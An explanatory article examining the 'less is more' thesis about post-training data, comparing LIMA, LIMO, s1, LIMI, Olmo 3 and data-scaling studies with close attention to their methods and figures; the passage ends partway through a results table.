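# How much post-training data a language model needs: the less-is-more thesis and what AI developers do

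## What post-training is and what the less-is-more thesis claims

Post-training turns a language model from a general text predictor into the assistant, reasoning model or software agent that people use. It follows pretraining on trillions of words of ordinary text and uses far less data. How little it can use is disputed. *LIMA*, short for "Less Is More for Alignment" (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper written largely at Meta, reported that a strong pretrained model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples held up well against commercial assistants. It concluded that almost all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Leading developers, including Meta, nevertheless went on to collect over a million human judgments, generate millions of synthetic examples and run long reinforcement learning.

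### How a base model becomes an assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer produces a base model by adjusting the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and code for every stage of training a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes theirs a convenient running example. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of documents, such as web pages, academic papers and files of code. A base model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Given the line "How to cook an omelette?", it might write a recipe or ten more titles from the index of a cookery site.

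Many developers now add midtraining, a shorter stage on more selected data. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with extra code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions and answers. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues included computer-generated puzzles with worked solutions from an OpenAI model, keeping only those whose answers a program confirmed. They also added instruction data to prepare the model for post-training. A base model from 2025 may therefore already have been trained on much material that a developer in 2023 would have saved for post-training, which complicates any claim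 about what "pretraining" supplies.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its data are demonstrations, which pair a prompt with a finished response, and the model learns to imitate the response under the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The omelette question is a real example from Zhou and colleagues, who used the titles of articles on the how-to site wikiHow as prompts and the articles as responses. Demonstrations can be written by people or by another model, and training one model on the outputs or probabilities of another is called distillation. Olmo 3's reasoning demonstrations were distilled largely from two openly available models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

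Judging a response is often easier than writing one. A comparison records that one of two responses to the same prompt is better; researchers also call this preference data. For the omelette, an annotator might prefer a recipe that gives the cooking time to one that leaves it out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use comparisons to train a reward model, a version of the language model that outputs a single score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, training reduces the loss

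−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between the two scores therefore stands for the odds that a person would prefer the first response. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of one means a probability of about 73%.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This step needs prompts but no new human labels. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its SFT version, because a model that optimizes the score too hard can produce high-scoring responses that people do not like.

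*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter method, DPO. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, DPO trains the language model directly on the preference data that RLHF would use to build a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. The pairs can also come from models rather than people. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, assuming the larger model's answer would be better.

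When a program can check the answer, developers can do without a learned reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each data item is a prompt with a checker, such as a mathematics problem with its reference answer or a programming task with tests. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, and the checker scores each one. In the Olmo 3 version, the training signal for an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of all attempts at the same prompt. If two of eight attempts pass, the signal is +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

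Rollouts are on-policy data, meaning data that the current version of the model has produced. Demonstrations usually come from elsewhere. Comparisons can be on-policy or not.

### What developers did before LIMA

By early 2023, developers had two established ways to build an assistant. One was instruction tuning, which is SFT on a large collection of language tasks such as translation or question answering, each with an instruction attached. Zhou and colleagues describe the data sets of the time as having several million examples. Two well-known collections were FLAN and T0, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each to compare with InstructGPT.

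The other was RLHF, which InstructGPT used on a smaller scale than its reputation suggests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. The training data had 12,725 prompts with demonstrations, 33,207 prompts with ranked responses, and 31,144 prompts without labels for the reinforcement learning step.

Contractors wrote most of the demonstration prompts, and some wrote one instruction with several question-and-answer pairs, from which OpenAI assembled several training examples, so there were fewer than 12,725 separate instructions. For the rankings, a contractor ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, so 33,207 prompts imply roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Zhou and colleagues wrote that RLHF drew on "millions of interactions with human annotators", which holds for InstructGPT only on the most generous count. Their thousand demonstrations were a tiny fraction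 of the number in an instruction-tuning collection, but about a thirteenth of the number OpenAI had used for SFT.

### The hypothesis and the claims inside it

Zhou and colleagues call their idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, and that alignment only shows it which of the many formats it has already seen are the right ones for answering users. A base model can produce forum quarrels, exam papers and recipes; on this view, post-training teaches it to keep to the kind of text a helpful assistant would write. "Alignment" here means little more than fitting a model to that role. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, prefer "adapted", to avoid confusion with the wider meaning of "alignment" in AI safety.

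The LIMA paper infers from this hypothesis that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model. It credits this corollary to *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), a slightly odd source. That paper fine-tuned models on one task at a time and did not deal with general assistants. Its conclusion also depends on the format of the task. A few hundred extra examples help a great deal when the possible answers are restricted, as in multiple choice, but only a larger model helps when the model must recall a fact unaided. The recall result fits the idea that facts come from pretraining. The restricted-answer result supports collecting more data at least as much as it supports stopping early.

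The less-is-more thesis, as people usually cite it, runs together several claims that could be true or false separately.

The sufficiency claim is that a small curated set of demonstrations is enough. This is incomplete without saying what the set must be enough for, since Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product. Testing the claim requires training two copies of the same base model, one on a thousand well-chosen demonstrations and the other on much more data. The result would count against the claim if the second model were clearly better at something users need, and stayed better when the thousand demonstrations were chosen more carefully. Comparing LIMA with GPT-4 cannot settle the question either way, because they started from different base models.

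The origin claim is that a model's abilities come from pretraining. Evidence against it would be a post-trained model that reliably solves a kind of problem its base model never solves, whatever the prompt and however many attempts it gets. A few isolated cases would not refute the hypothesis, because it includes the words "almost entirely". Such cases are also hard to confirm, because no finite number of failed attempts proves that the base model lacks the ability.

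The quantity claim is that more examples do not help unless they also add diversity or quality. Zhou and colleagues state it cautiously, writing that quantity alone "might not" have a measurable effect. Evidence against the claim would be responses that keep improving as a model is trained on ever larger samples of constant quality from one source. But a larger sample from a varied source usually contains more variety too, so a defender can attribute the improvement to diversity. The claim is therefore hard to test without a separate measure of diversity.

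Zhou and colleagues argue that if a model's abilities come from pretraining, a few examples should be enough to turn it into a good assistant. They then treat LIMA's success as strong support for the hypothesis. It is some support, but this second inference is weaker than the first, because a thousand examples could make a good assistant even if longer training would have added new abilities. Equally, every ability could come from pretraining and still take a great many examples to bring out reliably. Critics have tended to rule out this last possibility. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that some critics expect a model that already has a capability to reach its best performance after very little fine-tuning, and so count slow improvement as evidence against the hypothesis. Whether that is fair depends on what "capability" means, and the LIMA paper does not define that term, "knowledge"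 or "formats". Supporters cite different facts, only the first of which is about the amount of data: that a few examples are enough to adapt a model, that changing a small share of its parameters is enough, or that a good prompt is enough.

### Why "amount of data" has no single unit

The counts for Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model, leaving out a short stage on long documents, show the difficulty.

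| Stage | What the developer counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Tokens | 5.9 trillion |
| Midtraining | Tokens | 100 billion |
| SFT | Demonstrations | 2,268,468 |
| DPO | Pairs of responses | 200,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a checker or an AI judge | 104,869 |

The table's rows count different kinds of items, and even within a row an item can be almost any size, so the falling counts don't necessarily mean that each stage is smaller than the one before. About 750,000 of the demonstrations are solutions to mathematics problems. Each problem appears up to sixteen times with different solutions, so the number of distinct problems may be closer to 47,000.

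Response length affects the comparison even more. Contractors' demonstrations in InstructGPT's data had responses averaging 38 tokens, a sentence or two, while the wikiHow responses in LIMA's data averaged 1,811. Multiplying counts by average lengths gives about 620,000 tokens of response text for InstructGPT (validation data included) and about 685,000 for LIMA. LIMA therefore gave the model slightly more text to imitate, even though it used less than a tenth as many demonstrations.

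The time needed to produce an example varies just as widely. Kirstain and colleagues cite a pace of about one minute per question for a well-known reading-comprehension data set, or 480 in a working day. Writing a full answer in a consistent style takes far longer, and Zhou and colleagues name that effort as the main limitation of their approach. Ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons, but they overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they then treated all the comparisons from one prompt as a single unit.

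Using a checker shifts the work from people to computers. Olmo 3's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took roughly 5 times as much compute as the training updates for the larger model and 14 times as much for the smaller. Eight attempts at each of the 104,869 prompts would total over eight billion tokens, about ten thousand times the length of LIMA's training set. The number of prompts also doesn't indicate how long training lasted. Ettinger and colleagues later continued the larger model's run from 750 steps to 2,300, which took another 21 days on 224 processors.

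The items also provide different information. A demonstration gives a whole response, token by token, and its quality limits what imitation can achieve. A comparison shows only which of two responses is better, but it can be informative even when neither is good. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information about a rollout of thousands of tokens, but that information is about the model's own attempt. The score's value also changes as the model improves. Before training their smaller model, Ettinger and colleagues had it try each prompt eight times and discarded those it solved more than 62.5% of the time, though a weaker model could have learned from many of them.

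Developers who collect human comparisons must also decide whose judgment they want. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who stand in for the designers, annotators who supply evidence about some fact or about community opinion, and annotators who have authority to decide because they represent the public. A few well-briefed people might be enough to stand in for the designers. Representing the public requires a random or representative group, so ten thousand comparisons from a thousand people are more useful for that purpose than ten thousand from ten people.

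## Experiments with about a thousand examples

### LIMA's data and training

Most of LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations come from text that people wrote for each other online. Zhou and colleagues took 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, half of them on science and technology and half on subjects such as cooking and travel. They added 200 wikiHow articles and 150 pieces from a Reddit forum where one user posts the premise of a story and others write it. Another 50 came from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of tasks such as summarizing and paraphrasing, and the researchers wrote the last 200 themselves. The set includes 13 responses to harmful requests and has about 750,000 tokens.

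From each Stack Exchange forum, the LIMA researchers took the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. A program then removed answers that were too short, too long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. In the responses they wrote themselves, the researchers kept to one tone and usually acknowledged the question before answering it. The figure of 1,000 examples therefore doesn't reflect how much human judgment went into choosing and writing them. Stack Exchange users had already compared the answers by voting on them, and LIMA benefited from those votes without training on them directly.

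To make LIMA, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's base model LLaMA for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, which normally signals overfitting, but its own responses improved. The researchers had no automatic measure they could trust, so they used 50 development prompts to pick a version by hand from between the 5th and 10th epochs. LIMA used no reward model or reinforcement learning, but people still chose the version whose answers they thought best.

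### LIMA against other assistants

The test used 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a separate group of the paper's authors. For each prompt, crowd workers compared a response from LIMA with one from another assistant and either chose the better one or marked that neither was significantly better. GPT-4 judged the same pairs under the same instructions. Agreement, with half a point given when only one judge marked a tie, was 78% between GPT-4 and the crowd workers and 82% among the crowd workers themselves.

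Crowd workers rated LIMA's response as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's (Anthropic) in 46%, Bard's (Google) in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. This is the fairest comparison because no other rival shared LIMA's base model. It shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 poorer ones, though the comparison didn't test 52,000 good ones. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and found 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures.

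The 43% includes ties, so crowd workers preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of cases. When GPT-4 was the judge, it chose LIMA's response outright in only 19% of cases. Annotators could favor a response only by calling it "significantly better", so they might have recorded a modest but consistent advantage for GPT-4 as a series of ties.

A single response per prompt also can't show how reliable a model is. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often lead to a weak response from LIMA. With 300 prompts, chance could shift each percentage by about six points in either direction.

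The test prompts were not fully independent of the training data either. Zhou and colleagues admit in a footnote that the two groups of prompt authors had "significant contact" beforehand, which led to shared assumptions that show in the data. Of the 50 responses they graded, 43 were to prompts similar in format to training examples. The other seven were to unfamiliar prompts, so they added 13 more of that kind and found that 45% of the 20 responses were excellent and 20% failed. That is encouraging, but in a sample this small each response accounts for five percentage points.

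Annotators voted for the answer that best satisfied the request. Their instructions did not ask them to check facts or calculations, so a fluent answer containing an error could win. Zhou and colleagues ran no separate benchmark of mathematics, programming or factual recall. Their study supports the claim that about a thousand examples are enough for general helpfulness, as people judged it in early 2023, but it provides little evidence about skills where an answer is either right or wrong.

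### Where more examples helped LIMA and where they did not

All 1,000 demonstrations are single exchanges, but LIMA could still hold a conversation to some extent. In ten live conversations, 15 of its 42 responses failed, and in six of the ten it failed within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues, ten of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, and fine-tuned LLaMA again. Failures fell to 1 in 46 responses, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Similarly, in preliminary experiments, six examples with a fixed structure, such as a product page with named sections, were enough for LIMA to write a marketing plan to a given outline, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

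Zhou and colleagues read the jump in dialogue quality as a sign that the ability was already in the base model, and 30 dialogues do seem too few to teach conversation from nothing. But the result is also evidence against any fixed number of examples being enough, because a thousand demonstrations were not enough for dialogue until they included some dialogues. A commercial assistant has to handle many kinds of request, and each may need a few dozen examples of its own.

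To separate the effects of diversity, quality and quantity, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on sets of at least 2,000 examples, because training was less stable with 1,000. ChatGPT graded five responses to each test prompt for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 6. Training on filtered Stack Exchange answers produced significantly higher grades than training on the same number of wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. It also produced grades half a point higher than training on unfiltered Stack Exchange answers. Increasing the amount of filtered data up to 16-fold did not improve the grades.

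The half-point difference is the easiest of these results to interpret, because both sets came from the same site. Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in more than diversity, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The plateau is LIMA's main experimental support for the quantity claim, but the grading method weakens that support. ChatGPT's grading instructions cover relevance, clarity, completeness and detail, but not correctness, and they reserve the top grade for responses with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. If more data made a model's responses more accurate but no better organized, its grade might not have changed. The sampling may also have introduced a bias. If the larger sets were built by taking the highest-scoring questions first, each doubling added questions that users had rated lower.

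### Mathematical reasoning: LIMO and s1

Later work tried small training sets on skills whose results can be checked. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) fine-tuned models for competition mathematics. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang et al., 2025) fine-tuned models to act as agents, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. The usual mathematics test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. It has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

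| | LIMO | s1 | LIMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Ye and colleagues | Muennighoff and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
| Demonstrations | 817 | 1,000 | 78 |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GLM-4.5 (355 billion parameters) |
| Who wrote the solutions | DeepSeek R1, other models and people | Gemini Flash Thinking | GPT-5, working with four PhD students |
| Test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | AgencyBench |
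| Score before fine-tuning | 16.5% | 26.7% | 45.1% |
| Score after fine-tuning | 57.1% | 50.0% | 73.5% |
| Same starting model, larger set | 50.2% (114,000 examples) | 53.3% (59,000 examples) | 47.8% (10,000 examples) |

The same Qwen model's scores in the two mathematics projects differ by ten points. Ye and colleagues averaged its results over 16 attempts at each AIME problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues used one attempt with the randomness turned off. It is therefore safer to compare scores within a column than across columns.

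Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems. They removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that even R1 and similar models often failed to solve. They collected solutions from official answers, human experts and several models, and discarded the incorrect ones. They chose solutions that covered the difficult steps at greater length and included frequent checks of intermediate results. Selecting this small set therefore took a lot of computing by strong models.

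The paper's abstract contrasts LIMO's 57.1% with the 6.5% of a model fine-tuned on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a large collection of problems with conventional worked solutions. But the NuminaMath model did worse than the untouched Qwen model, which scored 16.5%. OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 examples, is a better comparison because its solutions came from R1. Training on it brought the same Qwen model to 50.2%, about two problems behind LIMO. Across ten benchmarks LIMO kept a wider lead, averaging 72.8% against 58.3%. However, the OpenThoughts model fell below the untouched Qwen model on several of them, including a set of Chinese primary-school problems, where it scored 39.0% against 56.7%. A drop like that on easy problems may come from a fault in the data or the training setup, so it is weak evidence that 114,000 examples are too many.

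Two smaller experiments in the LIMO paper varied the quality of the solutions and the difficulty of the problems. In the first, Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality. Training on the best instead of the worst added about 15 points on AIME and 12 on MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems. But models trained on the best solutions also wrote much longer responses, averaging 5,290 tokens compared with 230 for the worst, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of good organization from that of length. In the second, R1 wrote solutions to three sets of 500 problems of increasing difficulty. Training on the hardest set, past AIME problems, gave 51.5% on AIME 2024, 16 points more than training on the easiest. That implies a score of about 35% for the easiest set, twice that of the Qwen model before training, so 500 easy problems with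 R1's solutions were enough for a large part of the gain.

Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions and had Gemini write a reasoning trace for each, the working a model produces before its final answer. They dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled a thousand across 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. These examples contain 4.7 million tokens, about six times as many as LIMA's thousand. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Although a grading model judged only 53.6% of the training solutions correct, the fine-tuned model improved from 26.7% to 50.0%. This is easier to explain if the model picked up a habit of working at length and checking itself than if it learned new mathematics.

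They also tested a technique that needs no training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, they suppressed the stop marker and inserted "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. This raised its AIME score to 56.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, the reasoning model that many groups were trying to reproduce at the time, had scored 44.6%.

Fine-tuning on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, one more problem than fine-tuning on the selected thousand, and nearly identical results on MATH500 and graduate-level science questions. The 95% confidence interval for the AIME difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit from the extra data. A random thousand from the same pool gave 36.7%, almost 17 points below the full pool, and careful selection closed most of that gap with the same number of examples. This is good evidence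 for the sufficiency claim. It also shows that more data can make up for a lack of selection, although the full pool also contained more subjects and more hard problems.

*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) reports only small differences between models fine-tuned on similar and dissimilar problem sets, and concludes that careful curation may not be decisive. It also reports that models fine-tuned on small sets could potentially solve as many problems as R1 given enough attempts, but did not do so consistently. Adding data helped at a slowing, roughly logarithmic rate.

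A much larger set seemed to do better. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 examples from R1. Muennighoff and colleagues list its AIME score as 72.6% in their main results, but their appendix gives 58.3% for what appears to be the same model, which would put it barely ahead of LIMO. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's result.

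### Agent tasks: LIMI

Xiao and colleagues used only 78 demonstrations, but each one records a whole working session. The sessions average 42,400 tokens, so the set contains about 3.3 million tokens, more than four times as many as LIMA's. Sixty of the tasks came from the work of developers and researchers. GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from changes that programmers had proposed to public software projects. Four PhD students worked through every task with GPT-5, repeating each one until they succeeded.

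On AgencyBench, a benchmark of ten multi-part tasks in programming and research, fine-tuning on LIMI's examples raised GLM-4.5's score from 45.1% to 73.5%. The model scored 47.8% when trained instead on 10,000 demonstrations from an existing set for coding agents, and 36.7% when trained on 7,610 demonstrations for web agents. Xiao and colleagues give LIMI's advantage over the 10,000 demonstrations as 53.7%, and in one place as 53.7 percentage points. The 53.7% is a relative improvement, and the difference between the scores is 25.7 percentage points.

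The larger training sets differ from LIMI's in much more than size. They came from other groups, tools and kinds of task, whereas LIMI's demonstrations closely match the benchmark. Members of the research group behind LIMI built AgencyBench and the command-line environment used for both the training sessions and the tests. Many of the research tasks in the training set came from the group's own papers. One of those papers introduced the DynToM dataset, and one of the ten benchmark tasks is to compare models on it. The LIMI paper also illustrates its queries with a staged project to program the board game Gomoku, which is another of the ten tasks.

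Results on other benchmarks suggest that much of the gain was specific to this setting. Xiao and colleagues report an average across a wider set of benchmarks of 57.2% for LIMI and 43.0% for GLM-4.5, but that set includes AgencyBench. The other seven scores average about 45.6% for LIMI and 42.1% for GLM-4.5. Without the command-line tools, LIMI scored 50.0% and GLM-4.5 scored 48.7%. LIMI is good evidence that a few dozen long demonstrations can fit a capable agent to a particular environment and type of task, but much weaker evidence for the paper's general conclusion that autonomy comes from careful curation rather than abundant data.

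### Prior exposure and strong teachers

The main objection to all three successors is that they applied their small datasets to models that had already been through post-training, whereas LIMA started from a base model. Alibaba had already tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to follow instructions, and GLM-4.5 was a finished model trained in reasoning, coding and tool use. Starting from a post-trained model is typical of the field. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, found that only two of the projects it compared fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models, and it cites evidence that instruct models learn more efficiently from reasoning demonstrations.

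A count of demonstrations leaves out what it took to train the teacher model that wrote them. Muennighoff and colleagues note that DeepSeek built R1 with reinforcement learning on millions of samples, and their own follow-up shows how much the choice of teacher matters. A week after releasing s1, they kept the 1,000 questions, replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's, and trained the same Qwen model on them. The score on AIME 2025, an exam newer than the Qwen model, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

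Good solutions are not enough by themselves, though. Although the s1 questions and solutions helped a 32-billion-parameter model, *BREAD* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on them lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, whether the solutions came from Gemini or R1.

LIMO and s1 both rely on prior exposure to explain their results. In s1, Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that Qwen's pretraining included large amounts of reasoning data, so that a thousand examples only activated what the model had already learned. They compare this with LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis. In LIMO, Ye and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models in which pretraining has "comprehensively encoded" the relevant knowledge. Their answer on teachers is that reinforcement learning is a way of searching for good solutions that takes a lot of compute, and that once such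 solutions exist, another model needs only a few of them.

To test whether the result depends on pretraining, Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and size as the newer Qwen model, but Alibaba had pretrained it on less and poorer mathematical material. The older model reached 10.0% on AIME 2024, against 57.1% for LIMO, and 60.4% on MATH500, against 94.8%. The difference is far too large to be noise, and it shows that 817 examples are not enough for every model of that size. The comparison can't show that pretraining was responsible, because Alibaba had also improved its post-training between the two versions.

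This makes the reply only partly convincing. It is reasonable to say that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already do much of the mathematics, but that doesn't show the ability came from pretraining, since an instruct model has also learned from its developer's midtraining and post-training data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which retells the s1 experiment, nevertheless concludes that the reasoning capability is "latent in pretrained weights". The reply about teachers is sound but answers a narrower question. A small set may be enough to pass an ability on to another model even if first producing that ability took a great deal of post-training.

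A direct test would fine-tune two base models on the same thousand demonstrations, where the models differ only in whether their earlier training included reasoning data. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, though with far more fine-tuning data. They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One model was trained only on general text, including web pages, mathematics and code. For the others, questions with worked answers made up a fifth of the mixture. All the models then went through SFT on 4.8 million reasoning examples, followed by reinforcement learning.

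Akter and colleagues report that the model without early reasoning data never caught up with the others, even when given more SFT. The others' lead grew at each stage and reached 19% on the hardest benchmarks. Since millions of demonstrations could not make up for the missing exposure, a thousand probably would not have either. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) review more than 150 studies in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* and similarly conclude that sets like those of LIMO and s1 can bring out strong performance only when the skill is already within the starting model's reach.

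Akter and colleagues' experiment also supports the quantity claim in one respect. Adding more SFT data of mixed quality brought no average improvement and lowered mathematics scores by 5%, whereas a 0.4% addition of high-quality data helped consistently. However, the experiment complicates the origin claim, because it blurs what counts as an ability from pretraining. The early reasoning data that made such a difference was in the question-and-answer format that developers use for SFT, and some of it consisted of long, model-written solutions like those in the LIMO and s1 sets. Akter and colleagues had moved this data to an earlier stage, as developers do in midtraining.

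## Experiments that vary the amount of post-training data

Most comparisons between small and large training sets also change the source of the data, the teacher or the starting model. A cleaner experiment trains copies of one model on larger and larger samples of the same data. LIMA bases its claim about quantity mainly on such an experiment, in which 16 times as much Stack Exchange data did not change the grades ChatGPT gave the models' answers. Later researchers scored models on whether their answers were right, and mostly found that more data helped.

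### Up to ten thousand examples of one task

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They did the work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. They trained each model on one task at a time, with samples of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many of these sizes as the dataset allowed. The tasks were school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark), questions that require combining two facts, programming, and following precise instructions. For instruction following, they used two training sets, Conifer and Dolly. Conifer's prompts are full of constraints like those in the test, while Dolly's are ordinary requests such as "How do I start running?"

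Scores rose with the number of examples roughly as a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

Here P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Doubling D multiplies the score by 2^(1/b). For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so the fitted score at 1,000 examples is 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66), or 48.0%. At 2,000 examples it is 2^(1/7.66), or about 1.095, times as high, which is 52.5%. The same calculation for the other tasks shows how much the benefit of a second thousand examples varies.

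| Training data for Llama 3 8B | b | Fitted score, 1,000 examples | Fitted score, 2,000 examples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.66 | 48.0% | 52.5% | 4.5 |
| Two-fact questions | 7.77 | 28.1% | 30.7% | 2.6 |
| Programming | 23.43 | 36.4% | 37.5% | 1.1 |
| Instructions (Conifer) | 11.90 | 55.5% | 58.8% | 3.3 |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 21.12 | 42.9% | 44.3% | 1.4 |

These curves are rough summaries. On the two-fact test, which had only 100 questions, Raghavendra and colleagues report that a model trained on 1,000 examples scored 36%, well above the fitted 28%. The mathematics curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, so it must flatten somewhere beyond the range they tested.

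The models trained on larger samples also received more updates. Each model made three passes through its data, which took about 150 updates for 100 examples and 1,400 for the full 7,500 mathematics examples. Zhou and colleagues had trained LIMA for 15 passes. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from the extra updates, and training longer on the small samples would have helped to check this. The results still count against the sufficiency claim for mathematics, because the same base model did much better with more data. However, a thousand problems chosen more carefully might have closed part of the gap, as happened with s1.

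Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then leveled off, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. This supports the part of the superficial alignment hypothesis that says a model learns a format from very few examples. The researchers conclude from the continued drop in reasoning errors that models don't acquire all their capabilities in pretraining. The data don't establish this, because more examples could have made the model more reliable at reasoning it could already sometimes do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have since answered the argument with an information-theoretic definition of the hypothesis.

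For an experiment on factual knowledge, the researchers collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. For example, one direct question asks which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the matching two-step question asks who that artist's father is. The researchers then fine-tuned two models on the events: the base model, and a version already trained to answer two-step questions using older facts.

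Accuracy on the new two-step questions rose from 12% to 37% for the base model and from 27% to 55% for the model already trained on reasoning. Fine-tuning can evidently add facts that were missing from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that the earlier reasoning training helped the model absorb new knowledge, but the two models gained almost the same amount, 25 and 28 points. The reasoning training made a clearer difference when the researchers put the event in the prompt instead. The base model reached 34%, and the reasoning-trained model reached 71%.

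Zhou and colleagues wrote that a model's knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, so a hundred facts added in post-training are a small exception to their claim. Raghavendra and colleagues tested a stronger version, in which knowledge comes "entirely" from pretraining.

### Up to a million demonstrations

In *OpenThoughts*, the largest public study of demonstrations for reasoning, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices make a good training set, and then increased the set's size. Their student model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. In each of the main experiments, they changed one step in building the data, trained the student on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, programming and science.

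The source of the questions mattered most. When R1 wrote all the solutions, the best source of programming questions gave an average score of 38.8% and the worst gave 21.6%. Filtering the questions added about 6 points for programming, by keeping those a language model rated hardest, and about 4 for mathematics, by keeping those that drew the longest responses. The choice of teacher made a difference of another 2 or 3 points. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher on the benchmarks.

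These findings agree with LIMA that quality matters, but they give less support to the rest of its method. Questions from the two best programming sources gave 41.3%, while the same number of questions spread over 16 sources gave 36.4%, because adding variety had meant adding weaker sources. Discarding doubtful answers brought no clear benefit. Asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting many more questions, which gave the researchers an easy way to enlarge the data.

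They used these choices to build a set of 1.2 million examples, about 850,000 of them in mathematics. Scores for the same student model trained on two dataset sizes show where the additional data helped.

| Benchmark | Before training | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% |
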